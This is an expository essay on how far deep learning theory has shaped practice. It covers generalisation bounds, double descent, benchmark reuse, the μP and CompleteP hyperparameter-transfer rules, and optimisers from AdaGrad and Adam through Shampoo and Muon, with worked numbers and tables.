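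In the simplest case, a few coordinates of each input carry the signal and a huge number contain only noise. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent adds a signal term and a noise term. On a new example, the signal term is 4 in the correct direction and the noise term is close to zero, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training example, the noise term is about 32 in the correct direction, because the classifier has in effect stored the noise from every training example.

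If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the signal term is still 4 in the correct direction, but the noise term is 32 in the wrong one, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. The altered dataset was as likely to occur as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound has to cover the gap between the classifier's true error and its error on any typical dataset, including this one. That gap is almost 100 percentage points, because the classifier's true error is close to zero.

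They found the same effect by experiment in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate points on two nested spheres. Their title says "may", and the caution is justified because the proofs cover only specially built examples and bounds that limit the gap in both directions. The proofs also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

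Even a vacuous bound could help an engineer choose between designs if it ranked them correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested about 40 complexity measures this way in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven training and design settings, with three values each, which gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR10. In all, they trained more than 10,000 networks. For each measure they computed a rank correlation with the generalisation gap, where 1 means the measure orders the networks perfectly and −1 means it orders them exactly backwards.

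| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to parameter size | 0.48 |
| The true gap with a little noise added | 0.71 |

An engineer who chose the network with the lower VC dimension would have done worse than one choosing at random, because the deeper networks in this experiment generalised better. Of the main measures, sharpness predicted generalisation best. A network is "sharp" if small changes to its parameters noticeably raise its training error, and "flat" if it tolerates large ones.

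Jiang and colleagues also scored practitioners' existing rules of thumb, such as that a larger learning rate helps generalisation. The rules average about 0.59 over the seven settings, compared with 0.52 for the best sharpness measure. The comparison is a bit unfair to theory, because each rule covers only one setting and people had learned them from similar networks. But an engineer in 2019 would have gained little by replacing the rules with the best available measure.

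The measures did worse in later tests. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that each of 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Zhang and Louis (2025) report in *Position* that changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, could reduce the path norm of one image network from about 100,000 to about 0.1 with little effect on test error. They did find one bound that tracked the difficulty of different datasets well. It is based on how likely a network with random parameters is to fit the data, so it ignores the training procedure and can't help anyone choose one.

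### Double descent and the older advice

Textbooks used to draw test error as a U-shaped curve that falls as a growing model captures more of the pattern, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) describes how later research extended the U into a "double descent" curve. The error peaks at around the size where the model can only just fit all its training data, then falls again if the model keeps growing.

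Linear regression helps show why. With n examples, p independent Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ², fitting the noise adds an average error of σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is well below n. When p is well above n, the smallest-norm solution adds σ²n/(p − n − 1). With 100 examples, the added error is about 1.0σ² for 50 inputs, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110 and 0.11σ² for 1,000. When p equals n, only one solution fits the data exactly, and it usually needs large coefficients to match the noise. With many more inputs, the smallest-norm solution can spread the noise thinly over all of them. It also shrinks the true pattern somewhat, so a larger model isn't always better.

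Double descent undermined two pieces of advice: to keep models small relative to the data, and never to fit the training data exactly. Engineers had already been ignoring both for years, so it explained an existing practice. AlexNet came well before the double descent curve, and boosting experiments in the 1990s had shown test error falling long after training error reached zero.

The older advice wasn't entirely wrong. In the 2016 experiments, an ImageNet network trained without data augmentation peaked at 72.6% test accuracy, then fell to 67.2% as training went on. Large language models have also partly returned to the classical picture. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that a fixed computing budget is best used by training on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. A model that sees most of its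 text only once has little opportunity to memorise it, and the gap between training and test performance tends to be extremely small. The puzzle that Zhang and colleagues posed is much less urgent in practice for these models.

### Bounds that are not vacuous

Some theorists did manage to prove informative bounds. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used the PAC-Bayes approach, which bounds the average error of a whole cloud of networks. One first chooses a distribution P over parameter settings without looking at the data. After training, one chooses a second distribution, Q, around the trained network. The bound is then

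kl(training error, true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

Here kl measures how far apart the two error rates are, and KL(Q‖P) measures how much information it takes to get from P to Q. Sharpness matters in this theory because if the training error stays low across a wide region around the trained network, Q can be broad and KL(Q‖P) is small.

Their simplest task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. One network had 471,000 parameters, which would take 15 million bits to store at full precision, but its KL term was only 5,144, or about 7,400 bits. This makes the right-hand side of the inequality about 0.094. The cloud's average training error was 2.8%, so the highest true error consistent with the inequality is 16.1%. The measured test error was 3.4%. When they repeated the procedure with random labels, the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

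This was an achievement, since the classical bounds for the same networks were several orders of magnitude too large to be useful. But the theorem covers a modified version of the network, which was trained further to improve the bound and draws new random parameters for each prediction. The original network had a test error of 1.8%, and the 10,000 test images were enough to show that its true error was at most about half a percentage point higher.

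Language models were harder to bound. The words in a text aren't independent, and the usual measure of error has no upper limit, because a model can assign a tiny probability to the word that comes next. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples and capped the error by mixing a small amount of random guessing into the model's predictions. They then used a version of Langford's idea that functions with short descriptions get tighter bounds, and trained models in a form that they could compress to very few bits. This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including one with over 800 million parameters. However, Finzi and colleagues say that compressing a model by a factor of more than 100 severely impairs it.

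*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens rather than documents as data points. A dataset contains far more tokens than documents, so the models needed much less compression, and the method gave non-vacuous bounds for deployed models as large as LLaMA2-70B. Finzi and colleagues tightened this approach further and tested it on the Pythia family of open models. They measure error in nats per token, and a lower number means the model predicts the text better. In their worked example, the training error is about 2 nats and the bound adds about 1.8.

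| Model | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit classifier, 471,000 parameters (Dziugaite and Roy) | 16.1% | 3.4% | 50% |
| Digit classifier, 2.4 million parameters (Dziugaite and Roy) | 22.3% | 3.5% | 50% |
| Typical language model (Finzi and colleagues) | about 3.8 nats | about 2 nats (training) | about 11 nats |

An error of 2 nats is like choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats is like choosing among about 45. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound rules out a lot, but it's still far from the tiny gap engineers observe.

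A bound can also be tight for the wrong reason. Zhang and Louis examined an earlier compression bound for image networks and found that errors introduced by compression made up most of its numerical value, while the term for the network's complexity hardly changed with the amount of data. They concluded that such a bound may describe the compression method better than it explains why the original network generalises.

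It is hard to find an engineering decision that any of these bounds changed. Finzi and colleagues say that their focus is "high-level understanding rather than algorithmic intervention". Mostly, engineering influenced the bounds, because the compression schemes came from engineers who wanted to adapt or run models on less hardware. Langford's best argument for training-set bounds, that a held-out test uses up valuable data, is also weak when a developer can set aside a tiny fraction of a huge body of text. Even a perfectly tight bound of this type would cover only next-token prediction on text like the training text, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of what a model writes may matter more.

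### A training method from a bound

The best candidate for practical influence is sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. Two of them, Mobahi and Neyshabur, had also worked on the comparison of 40 measures in which sharpness came out ahead. They used a PAC-Bayes bound to motivate a new training objective. Ordinary training looks for parameters w with a low loss L(w), where the loss is the measure of error that training reduces. SAM looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

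minimise over w the largest value of L(w + ε) for any shift ε of length at most ρ

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and computes the gradient again at that point. It then returns to the original parameters and updates them with the second gradient.

Zhang and Louis say that SAM typically improves accuracy, so here a bound with little numerical value helped produce a useful method. It is less clear how much credit the bound deserves. The idea that flat solutions generalise better goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, and experiments with large batches had revived it before SAM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in 2022 that the PAC-Bayes explanation of SAM's success is incomplete. The bound concerns random shifts of the parameters, while the algorithm guards against the worst shift.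 Without the theorem, someone would probably still have tried penalising sharpness, though perhaps a few years later.

Whether practitioners use SAM today seems to depend mostly on how much computation they can spare, because computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the amount needed. That is practical for many image classifiers but hard to justify for a training run that already takes months, and published recipes for large language models generally leave SAM out.

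### What engineers relied on instead

Engineers could always test networks on held-out data. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) pointed out that held-out data gives numerically tight guarantees for deep networks. This is enough for a single network and a fresh test set. Public benchmarks are more complicated, because thousands of researchers test their models on the same images.

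The finite-class bound gives some idea of the danger of reusing a test set. If researchers fix 1,000 models in advance and test them all on CIFAR10's 10,000 test images, the margin of error grows only from 1.2 percentage points for a single model to 2.2. In practice, researchers look at each score before designing the next model. A test on 10,000 images has 10,001 possible scores, so after 1,000 rounds they could have arrived at any of roughly 10,001^1,000 models. The margin for that many models is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful. On this reasoning, a decade of progress on a benchmark might have been largely overfitting to its test set.

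Recht and colleagues (2019) tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* whether researchers had been tuning their models to the test images. They built new test sets for CIFAR10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as possible, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked in roughly the same order, and gains on the old test sets corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If the earlier gains had come from tuning to the old images, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

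So the benchmarks ranked models reliably but predicted their error rates poorly, even on images collected in nearly the same way. Hardt's case for a science of benchmarks starts from this kind of result. Benchmarks worked much better than the theory of repeated testing gave reason to expect, and he thinks researchers should find out why, and when benchmarks will stop working. A reliable ranking was enough for engineers, who mostly need to choose between models. Someone who has to certify an error rate needs more, and the training-set bounds would not have helped, because they assume that the distribution stays the same.

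### How the research community moved

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) studied 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They tracked the researchers' work until 2022, as deep learning displaced older statistical methods. Those who had been most successful before, or who belonged to long-established teams, adapted more slowly, and their citation rankings fell. The researchers who gained most moved towards deep learning but kept some connection to their earlier expertise. Citations measure attention, so the falling rankings don't show that the older work was wrong or that continuing it was a mistake. But the loss of citations probably reduced the amount of classical theory being done, regardless of its merits.

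*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, puts more weight on the 2016 random-label paper. The title refers to that paper, though the post's author admits to exaggerating a bit. The author entered the field in early 2016 and remembers cautious optimism that someone would soon find the right measure of simplicity and derive bounds that applied in practice. The title fits what happened to bounds based only on the class or the algorithm. It fits less well with the PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, nearly all of which came later. Engineers had not been using any of the bounds that the 2016 paper undermined.

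One commenter objected that theorists now have other tools, and that physicists also had to combine many partial theories before they understood the sun. The author replied with the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the evidence from biology. Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity or relativity, and more work with the physics he had would not have corrected his answer. The author wants more investment in theory, but is sceptical of any approach without a comparably new idea or interesting experimental results.

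## Can theory tell engineers how to set up a larger network?

Generalisation bounds barely helped engineers build networks, but research on very wide networks has given them a usable recipe for choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The network learns slowly if the rate is too low, but training can diverge if it is too high, meaning that the loss shoots up and doesn't recover.

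The best learning rate depends on the network's width, which is the number of units in each layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The rate that suited the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest, or made training diverge. Trying many rates on a model with billions of parameters costs too much, so engineers would rather tune a small model and work out the large model's settings from it.

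### Starting at the right size

The theory began with the simpler problem of how large to make the random starting weights. A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are about 1 in size and the weights have variance v, the sum has variance nv. Setting v to 1/n therefore keeps the sum about 1 in size, however wide the network is. LeCun and colleagues published this rule in 1998.

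Xavier initialisation later refined this rule by using the average of a layer's input and output widths, because gradients pass backwards through the same weights. He initialisation doubles the variance to 2/n for networks whose units set negative values to zero, since these units discard half the signal on average. Without the doubling, the signal's mean square would shrink by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, over 30 layers. Rules of this type are now defaults in standard software and have changed what nearly everyone does, although the mathematics takes only a few lines.

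Two 2016 papers, by Poole et al. and Schoenholz et al., developed the idea into a proper theory. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the sums follow a Gaussian distribution, so a formula can track their variances and correlations exactly from layer to layer. The formula shows whether two similar inputs become indistinguishable after many layers or diverge chaotically. Schoenholz et al. found that very deep networks train best near the boundary between these cases. But the theory described networks only before training.

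### Two kinds of infinite width

Suppose a network's output is the sum of N hidden units' contributions, divided by √N. If all the contributions change in the same direction, each needs to change by only 1/√N to change the output by 1. With 10,000 units, each changes by 0.01. As N goes to infinity, the change in each unit shrinks to zero, but the output can still change.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that training such a network amounts to fitting a linear model to fixed features. A function called the neural tangent kernel describes the whole process, and theorists could now prove that training converges. But this description omits feature learning, an essential part of how real networks train, in which hidden units come to respond to useful patterns in the data. In the tangent kernel limit, what the hidden units respond to does not change during training.

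Dividing by N instead of √N forces each contribution to change by about 1, so the features do change. Several groups worked out this "mean-field" limit around the same time. They replaced the individual units with a distribution, as physicists do when studying a gas, and calculated how it evolves. For a few years, the theory covered only networks with a single hidden layer.

Greg Yang extended it to deeper networks in a series of papers called Tensor Programs, which give a general method for calculating how a network behaves as its width grows. Yang and Hu (2021) wrote hyperparameters such as the learning rate as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers lead to sensible training at infinite width. Simon and colleagues explain that whenever training neither blows up nor gets stuck, the features either stay fixed or change during training. Yang and Hu chose the powers that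 let every layer learn as much as it can without training blowing up, and called this choice the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

### Deriving the rule

The proofs are long, but one can derive the rule by estimating how far each layer's output moves in one training step. Adam, for example, a common algorithm for adjusting the parameters, rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, whatever the size of its gradient.

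- A hidden unit adds up n products. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights move in directions that match the inputs. The n changes add up instead of cancelling, and the sum moves by about nη. To keep this movement the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n.
- The embedding layer turns each token into a list of n numbers by looking them up in a table. Each number moves by about η, and there is no sum over n, so the learning rate should stay constant.
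- An output unit adds up n products, so its learning rate should also be proportional to 1/n. Its starting weights need to change too. Training moves the hidden units in directions that match these weights, which shifts the output by about n times a typical weight. The weights therefore have to start at a size of about 1/n, rather than the usual 1/√n.

The older rules relied on the fact that a sum of n random terms grows like √n. During training the terms become aligned, so their sum grows like n. For the same reason, μP changes attention in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Transformers compare tokens by multiplying two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adding the products, and μP divides that sum by d instead of √d.

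Suppose an engineer finds that a learning rate of 0.003 works best at width 256, and she wants to train a network of width 8,192. The width grows by a factor of 32, so μP gives these settings:

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Hidden-layer learning rate | 0.003 | 0.000094 |
| Output-layer learning rate | 0.003 | 0.000094 |
| Typical starting weight, hidden layers | 0.063 | 0.011 |
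| Typical starting weight, output layer | 0.063 | 0.002 |

No single learning rate suits the whole network, because keeping 0.003 everywhere would move the hidden layers' outputs 32 times too far at each step, and if she divided every rate by 32, the embeddings would learn 32 times too slowly. Yang and colleagues observed this imbalance in a transformer with standard settings. After one step of training, the attention scores and final outputs had moved further in wider networks, but the word embeddings had not.

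### Testing it on BERT and GPT-3

Yang and colleagues called their procedure μTransfer. They tuned a small proxy model, then copied its settings to the large target model using the μP rules. Their two largest tests were on language models:

| Target model | Proxy model | Cost of tuning | Published result | With μTransfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | about one full training run | 86.3% | 87.0% |
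| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% of a full training run | 67.4% | 72.0% |

The BERT scores are for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and the GPT-3 scores are for choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag, with no examples given). Copying the small model's settings to BERT-large without μP made training diverge. On a translation model with 211 million parameters, μTransfer only matched the default settings, which other engineers had probably tuned heavily. Tuning the full model directly with the same amount of computation did worse.

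The BERT result is better evidence for μTransfer than the GPT-3 result, even though the BERT model is much smaller. The GPT-3 model tuned with μTransfer was comparable to a published one twice its size, but it also used a newer way of representing word order. Yang and colleagues retrained the original model to remove such differences, then discovered that they had mistakenly left it with the old method. They also trained the μTransfer model at higher numerical precision, because it kept diverging otherwise. Some of the improvement may come from these changes.

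The theory does not fully explain why this works. Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a small width while performance keeps improving with size. Yang and colleagues called this a puzzle and left it to future work. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width. That proof covers only linear networks and appeared years after engineers could download the software. So μP is a design rule that theory suggested and experiments confirmed. It also offers little guidance on generalisation, because it mainly concerns how fast the training loss falls. Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, don't transfer well.

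### From width to depth

Engineers also make networks deeper. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so the total can grow with the number of layers, L. If the layers' outputs behave like random steps, dividing each by √L keeps the total from growing with L. If they point in the same direction, the right divisor is L.

Theorists disagreed about which to use. Yang and co-authors favoured √L and argued that settings could not truly transfer across depth with either choice. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two and found that dividing by L worked. With this version, called CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed stable from 2 layers to 128. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 12% less computation than μP at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34% less in a very deep network of 179 layers. Theory had narrowed the choice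 to two serious candidates, but researchers needed experiments to pick the right one.

### Do developers use it?

*Summer-22B* (2026), a report on building a video model, provides some direct evidence of use. It describes moving settings from models with 30 million parameters to models with 1 billion, and from 1,000 training steps to 100,000, with minimal adjustment. Research by developers also shows interest in the method, but not that they used it to train a released model. Staff at Cerebras, an AI chip company, helped write the CompleteP paper. One of them, Joel Hestness, also worked on *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extends the rules to a newer type of attention and notes that such rules can be hard to derive for new architectures.

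The largest labs publish little about how they set learning rates, but it seems likely that some of them use μP or something close to it. Yang and colleagues ran their GPT-3 experiment with an updated version of the model's original code, so people with access to OpenAI's systems had the method by 2022.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compared μP with ordinary settings on models of about 10 million to 500 million parameters. The best learning rate varied by a factor of two under μP and a factor of five without it. But the ordinary settings gave a lower loss at every size, so an engineer able to tune each model would have done better without μP.

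The main rival to μP is to fit a curve. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, measured the best learning rate for models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

learning rate = 38.5 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

In the fitted formula, doubling the amount of data lowers the learning rate by about 22%, and doubling the model size lowers it by about 14%. In tests on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, a single learning rate from the formula consistently beat an extended version of μTransfer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μTransfer after a final stage of training.

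Zhou and colleagues also looked for the blow-up that μP was meant to prevent, and didn't find it. Their models used QK-Norm, which rescales two lists of numbers before attention compares them. When they left this step out of the calculation, the attention scores did blow up with width. With QK-Norm, engineers had evidently found another way to control part of the problem.

This was a hard test for μP, though, because the models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The original theory did not cover such models, and *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) still describes reliable transfer as an open problem for those with very many experts. The two approaches can also be combined. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses μP to adjust for width and an experimentally tested cube-root rule to adjust for training length.

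### Was the theory needed?

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tried to find out which part of μP produces its benefit. They identified four differences between μP and standard settings and tested all 16 combinations on language models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Nearly all of the benefit came from the embedding layer's higher learning rate, and standard settings with that one change matched μP.

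They also point out that real training runs violate the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes few training steps relative to the width, but practical runs have many. It also assumes that updates align fully with the signals they act on, which doesn't happen even late in training. Kalra and Barkeshli used one dataset and ran each configuration once, so their result may not hold in other settings. Zhou and colleagues gained nothing from using a separate learning rate for the embeddings, perhaps because their models were already more stable.

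If one line of code captures most of the benefit, engineers might have found it without any theory. *Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about Simon and colleagues' paper, makes a similar argument. The author accepts that μP is a notable exception to theory's poor practical record, but says that one can also derive it from experiments or a simple toy model, and adds that, based on conversations with deep learning engineers, academic theories of this type have not been useful for language models. This evidence is informal and hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' description of μTransfer as "widely adopted".

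A few days later, the same author published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The author had remembered μP as the work of one genius, but after reading the papers by Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues, realised that Yang, who had collaborated with Schoenholz, was building on an existing line of research. That research had made cumulative progress, and experiments had confirmed some of its predictions. The author did not withdraw the point about toy models, and still thinks a theory of why networks generalise is far from established.

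The short derivation supports the sceptics, since it needs no theorem about infinite width. But a short argument is much easier to find when one already knows the answer. Engineers had used the rules for starting weights for years, and applying the same reasoning to training updates looks like a small step in hindsight. Theorists seem to have taken it because they had learned from the tangent kernel limit that a wide network could stop learning features, and they wanted to know how to prevent that.

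Engineers would still have managed without μP. Kaplan and colleagues had already related the learning rate to model size in 2020, and someone would probably have noticed that the embeddings were learning too slowly. The theory probably helped engineers find good settings for large models a few years sooner.

The benefit went mostly to capabilities, because engineers can now train better models for the same money. In the comments on the second post, the author agrees that μP by itself is not relevant to safety. μP may still help safety indirectly. *σTransfer* (2026), for example, applies the same idea to a method for estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are, so that engineers can tune the method on a small network instead of a large one.

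## Did theory give us the algorithms that train today's models?

A learning rate is one setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Developers of large language models mostly use more elaborate optimisers, such as Adam and Muon, and then often train the models further with reinforcement learning methods such as PPO. Adam, Muon and PPO all descend from papers that proved theorems, but engineers use the formulas in settings where most of the theorems' assumptions don't hold.

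### From regret to Adam

Adam's ancestor, AdaGrad, came out of online learning, a branch of learning theory that does without the i.i.d. assumption. In round t, a learner picks parameters x_t and then sees a loss function f_t, which in practice is the loss on the next batch of examples. Its regret after T rounds is the extra loss it has suffered compared with the best fixed choice of parameters:

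R(T) = Σ f_t(x_t) − (the smallest possible value of Σ f_t(x) for a single x)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round falls to zero, and the learner eventually does about as well as if it had seen all the data in advance. The proofs assume that every loss function is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys.

Take a single parameter that stays within a distance D of its best value. With a fixed learning rate η, the regret of gradient descent is at most

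D²/(2η) + (η/2) × (sum of the squared gradients)

The first term is large when η is small, because the parameter takes a long time to reach its best value. The second is large when η is large, because the parameter overshoots. The best η is D divided by the square root of the sum, but the sum isn't known until training ends. In *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011) replaced the final sum with the sum so far, separately for each parameter. They proved a bound only √2 times as large as the one for the best fixed rates.

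Suppose one word appears in 10,000 training examples and another in 100, and each appearance produces a gradient of size 1. After training on them, AdaGrad has divided the learning rate by 100 for the common word and by 10 for the rare one, the square roots of their counts, so each appearance of the rare word changes the model more. Practitioners already gave rare words extra weight by hand, and mathematicians had been adapting step sizes since the 1970s. The theorem's most specific contribution was the square root, which Duchi and colleagues call a consequence of their formal analysis.

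Duchi, Hazan and Singer, who introduced AdaGrad, made the first simplification themselves. A fuller version of the algorithm also tracks how the gradients of different parameters vary together, but for a million parameters that takes a table of 10^12 numbers. They called this impractical and kept only the table's diagonal.

In neural networks, AdaGrad's learning rate often fell too fast, because the sum can only grow. RMSProp avoids this by replacing the sum with a running average of recent squared gradients. It appeared in lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky (2012), *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, who credit it to unpublished work by Tijmen Tieleman. They present it as a repair of rprop, an older method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose a weight gets a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. These cancel out, so the weight should stay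 roughly where it is, but rprop moves it nine steps one way and one step back. RMSProp divides all ten gradients by similar numbers, so they nearly cancel. (Not quite: with the averaging rate on the slides, the nine small gradients move the weight by 3.15 times the learning rate, and the large one moves it back by 2.47.)

The slides contain no theorem and don't mention AdaGrad. That is fairly strong evidence that engineers would have arrived at separate learning rates for each parameter at about the same time without the regret bound.

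Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined the two methods and added a running average of the gradient itself. For a parameter w with gradient g, the usual settings give:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η × m/√v

Both averages start at zero, so Adam also scales them up in early steps. Without this correction, the first step would be about three times too large. The corrected steps are mostly no larger than about η, so η is fairly easy to choose.

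Kingma and Ba also claimed a regret bound for Adam that grows like √T over T steps. Their theorem assumes convex losses and a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t, and they acknowledged that it doesn't apply to non-convex problems, which include training neural networks. The evidence for using Adam on neural networks came from experiments.

### An error in the proof

The proof was also wrong. It assumed that a parameter's effective learning rate never increases, but Adam's v shrinks when small gradients follow a large one. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a paper they first presented in 2018, gave a simple convex problem on which Adam fails. A parameter x must stay between −1 and 1, and the loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C is greater than 2. With C = 3, the three losses add up to x, so the best choice is −1. Their example switches off the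 averaging of gradients and gives v a very short memory (v ← 0.1v + 0.9g²). Once v has settled into a cycle, the steps are as follows, in multiples of the learning rate:

| Slope of the loss | Adam divides by | Adam's step | AMSGrad divides by | AMSGrad's step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.86 | 1.05 left | 2.86 | 1.05 left |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.76 right | 2.86 | 0.35 right |
| −1 | 1.04 | 0.97 right | 2.86 | 0.35 right |
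| Whole cycle | | 0.68 right | | 0.35 left |

Adam drifts to x = 1, the worst possible point. It fails in the same way as RMSProp with Hinton's weight, but more severely. Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so its effective learning rate can't rise. They proved a regret bound for it, and in their preliminary experiments it performed as well as Adam or better.

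Engineers mostly kept using Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. According to *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020), theorists often analysed a different algorithm, AMSGrad, to understand why methods like Adam succeed.

In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) have since proved that for every fixed choice of Adam's two averaging rates, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails, and that AdamW and Muon can fail in the same way. They note that BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used averaging rates covered by the earlier counterexamples.

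These results have had little effect on practice, and I think... engineers had reasonable grounds for ignoring them.

 

To construct a counterexample, one fixes Adam's settings first and then looks for a problem on which they fail. An engineer starts with the problem and changes the settings until training works, and Heilman and Mohanty cite proofs that suitable settings exist when they are chosen after the problem. With the usual β2 of 0.999, v, the running average of squared gradients, covers roughly a thousand steps, so it hardly changes within a short cycle. An engineer can also notice this kind of failure because the loss stops falling.

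### Shampoo and Muon

*Shampoo* (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) brought back a smaller version of the table that Duchi and colleagues had dropped. It exploits the fact that most of a network's weights are arranged in matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, full AdaGrad would need a table of about 2.8 × 10^14 numbers. Shampoo keeps one table for the rows and one for the columns, about 34 million numbers in all, and still has a regret bound for convex losses. In the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, which timed optimisers on a range of tasks, a version of Shampoo won the main track and trained about 28% faster than the baseline.

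Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix G by a root of each table:

update = L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

L is the sum of GGᵀ over all steps so far, and R is the same sum for GᵀG. Like any matrix, the gradient G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the gradient's strength in each. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) pointed out in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that if L and R include only the current gradient, the two roots cancel Σ exactly and leave UVᵀ, which has the same strength in every direction.

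Muon, which Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024, applies this operation to a running average of the gradient. It approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which are fast on modern chips. Jordan worked on it during a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where testing a new idea took minutes. Like Shampoo, Muon treats weights as matrices, but it doesn't use the accumulated history, so the regret bound that depended on that history doesn't carry over.

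The evidence that Muon works at scale is good. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) gives these losses for models with 1.2 billion parameters, where "Chinchilla" is a standard amount of data for a model's size:

| Optimiser | 1× Chinchilla | 8× Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 2.943 | 2.801 |
| Muon | 2.895 | 2.738 |

Liu and colleagues used Muon in 2025 to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that they first had to add AdamW's weight decay and adjust the size of the updates. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used a modified Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the developers of a Portuguese-language model adopted Muon after a trial on 25 billion tokens, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* includes Muon in a recipe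 meant to mirror frontier training. These recipes generally still train the embeddings with AdamW. The leading American labs seldom disclose their optimisers, so it is unclear how many of the largest training runs use Muon.

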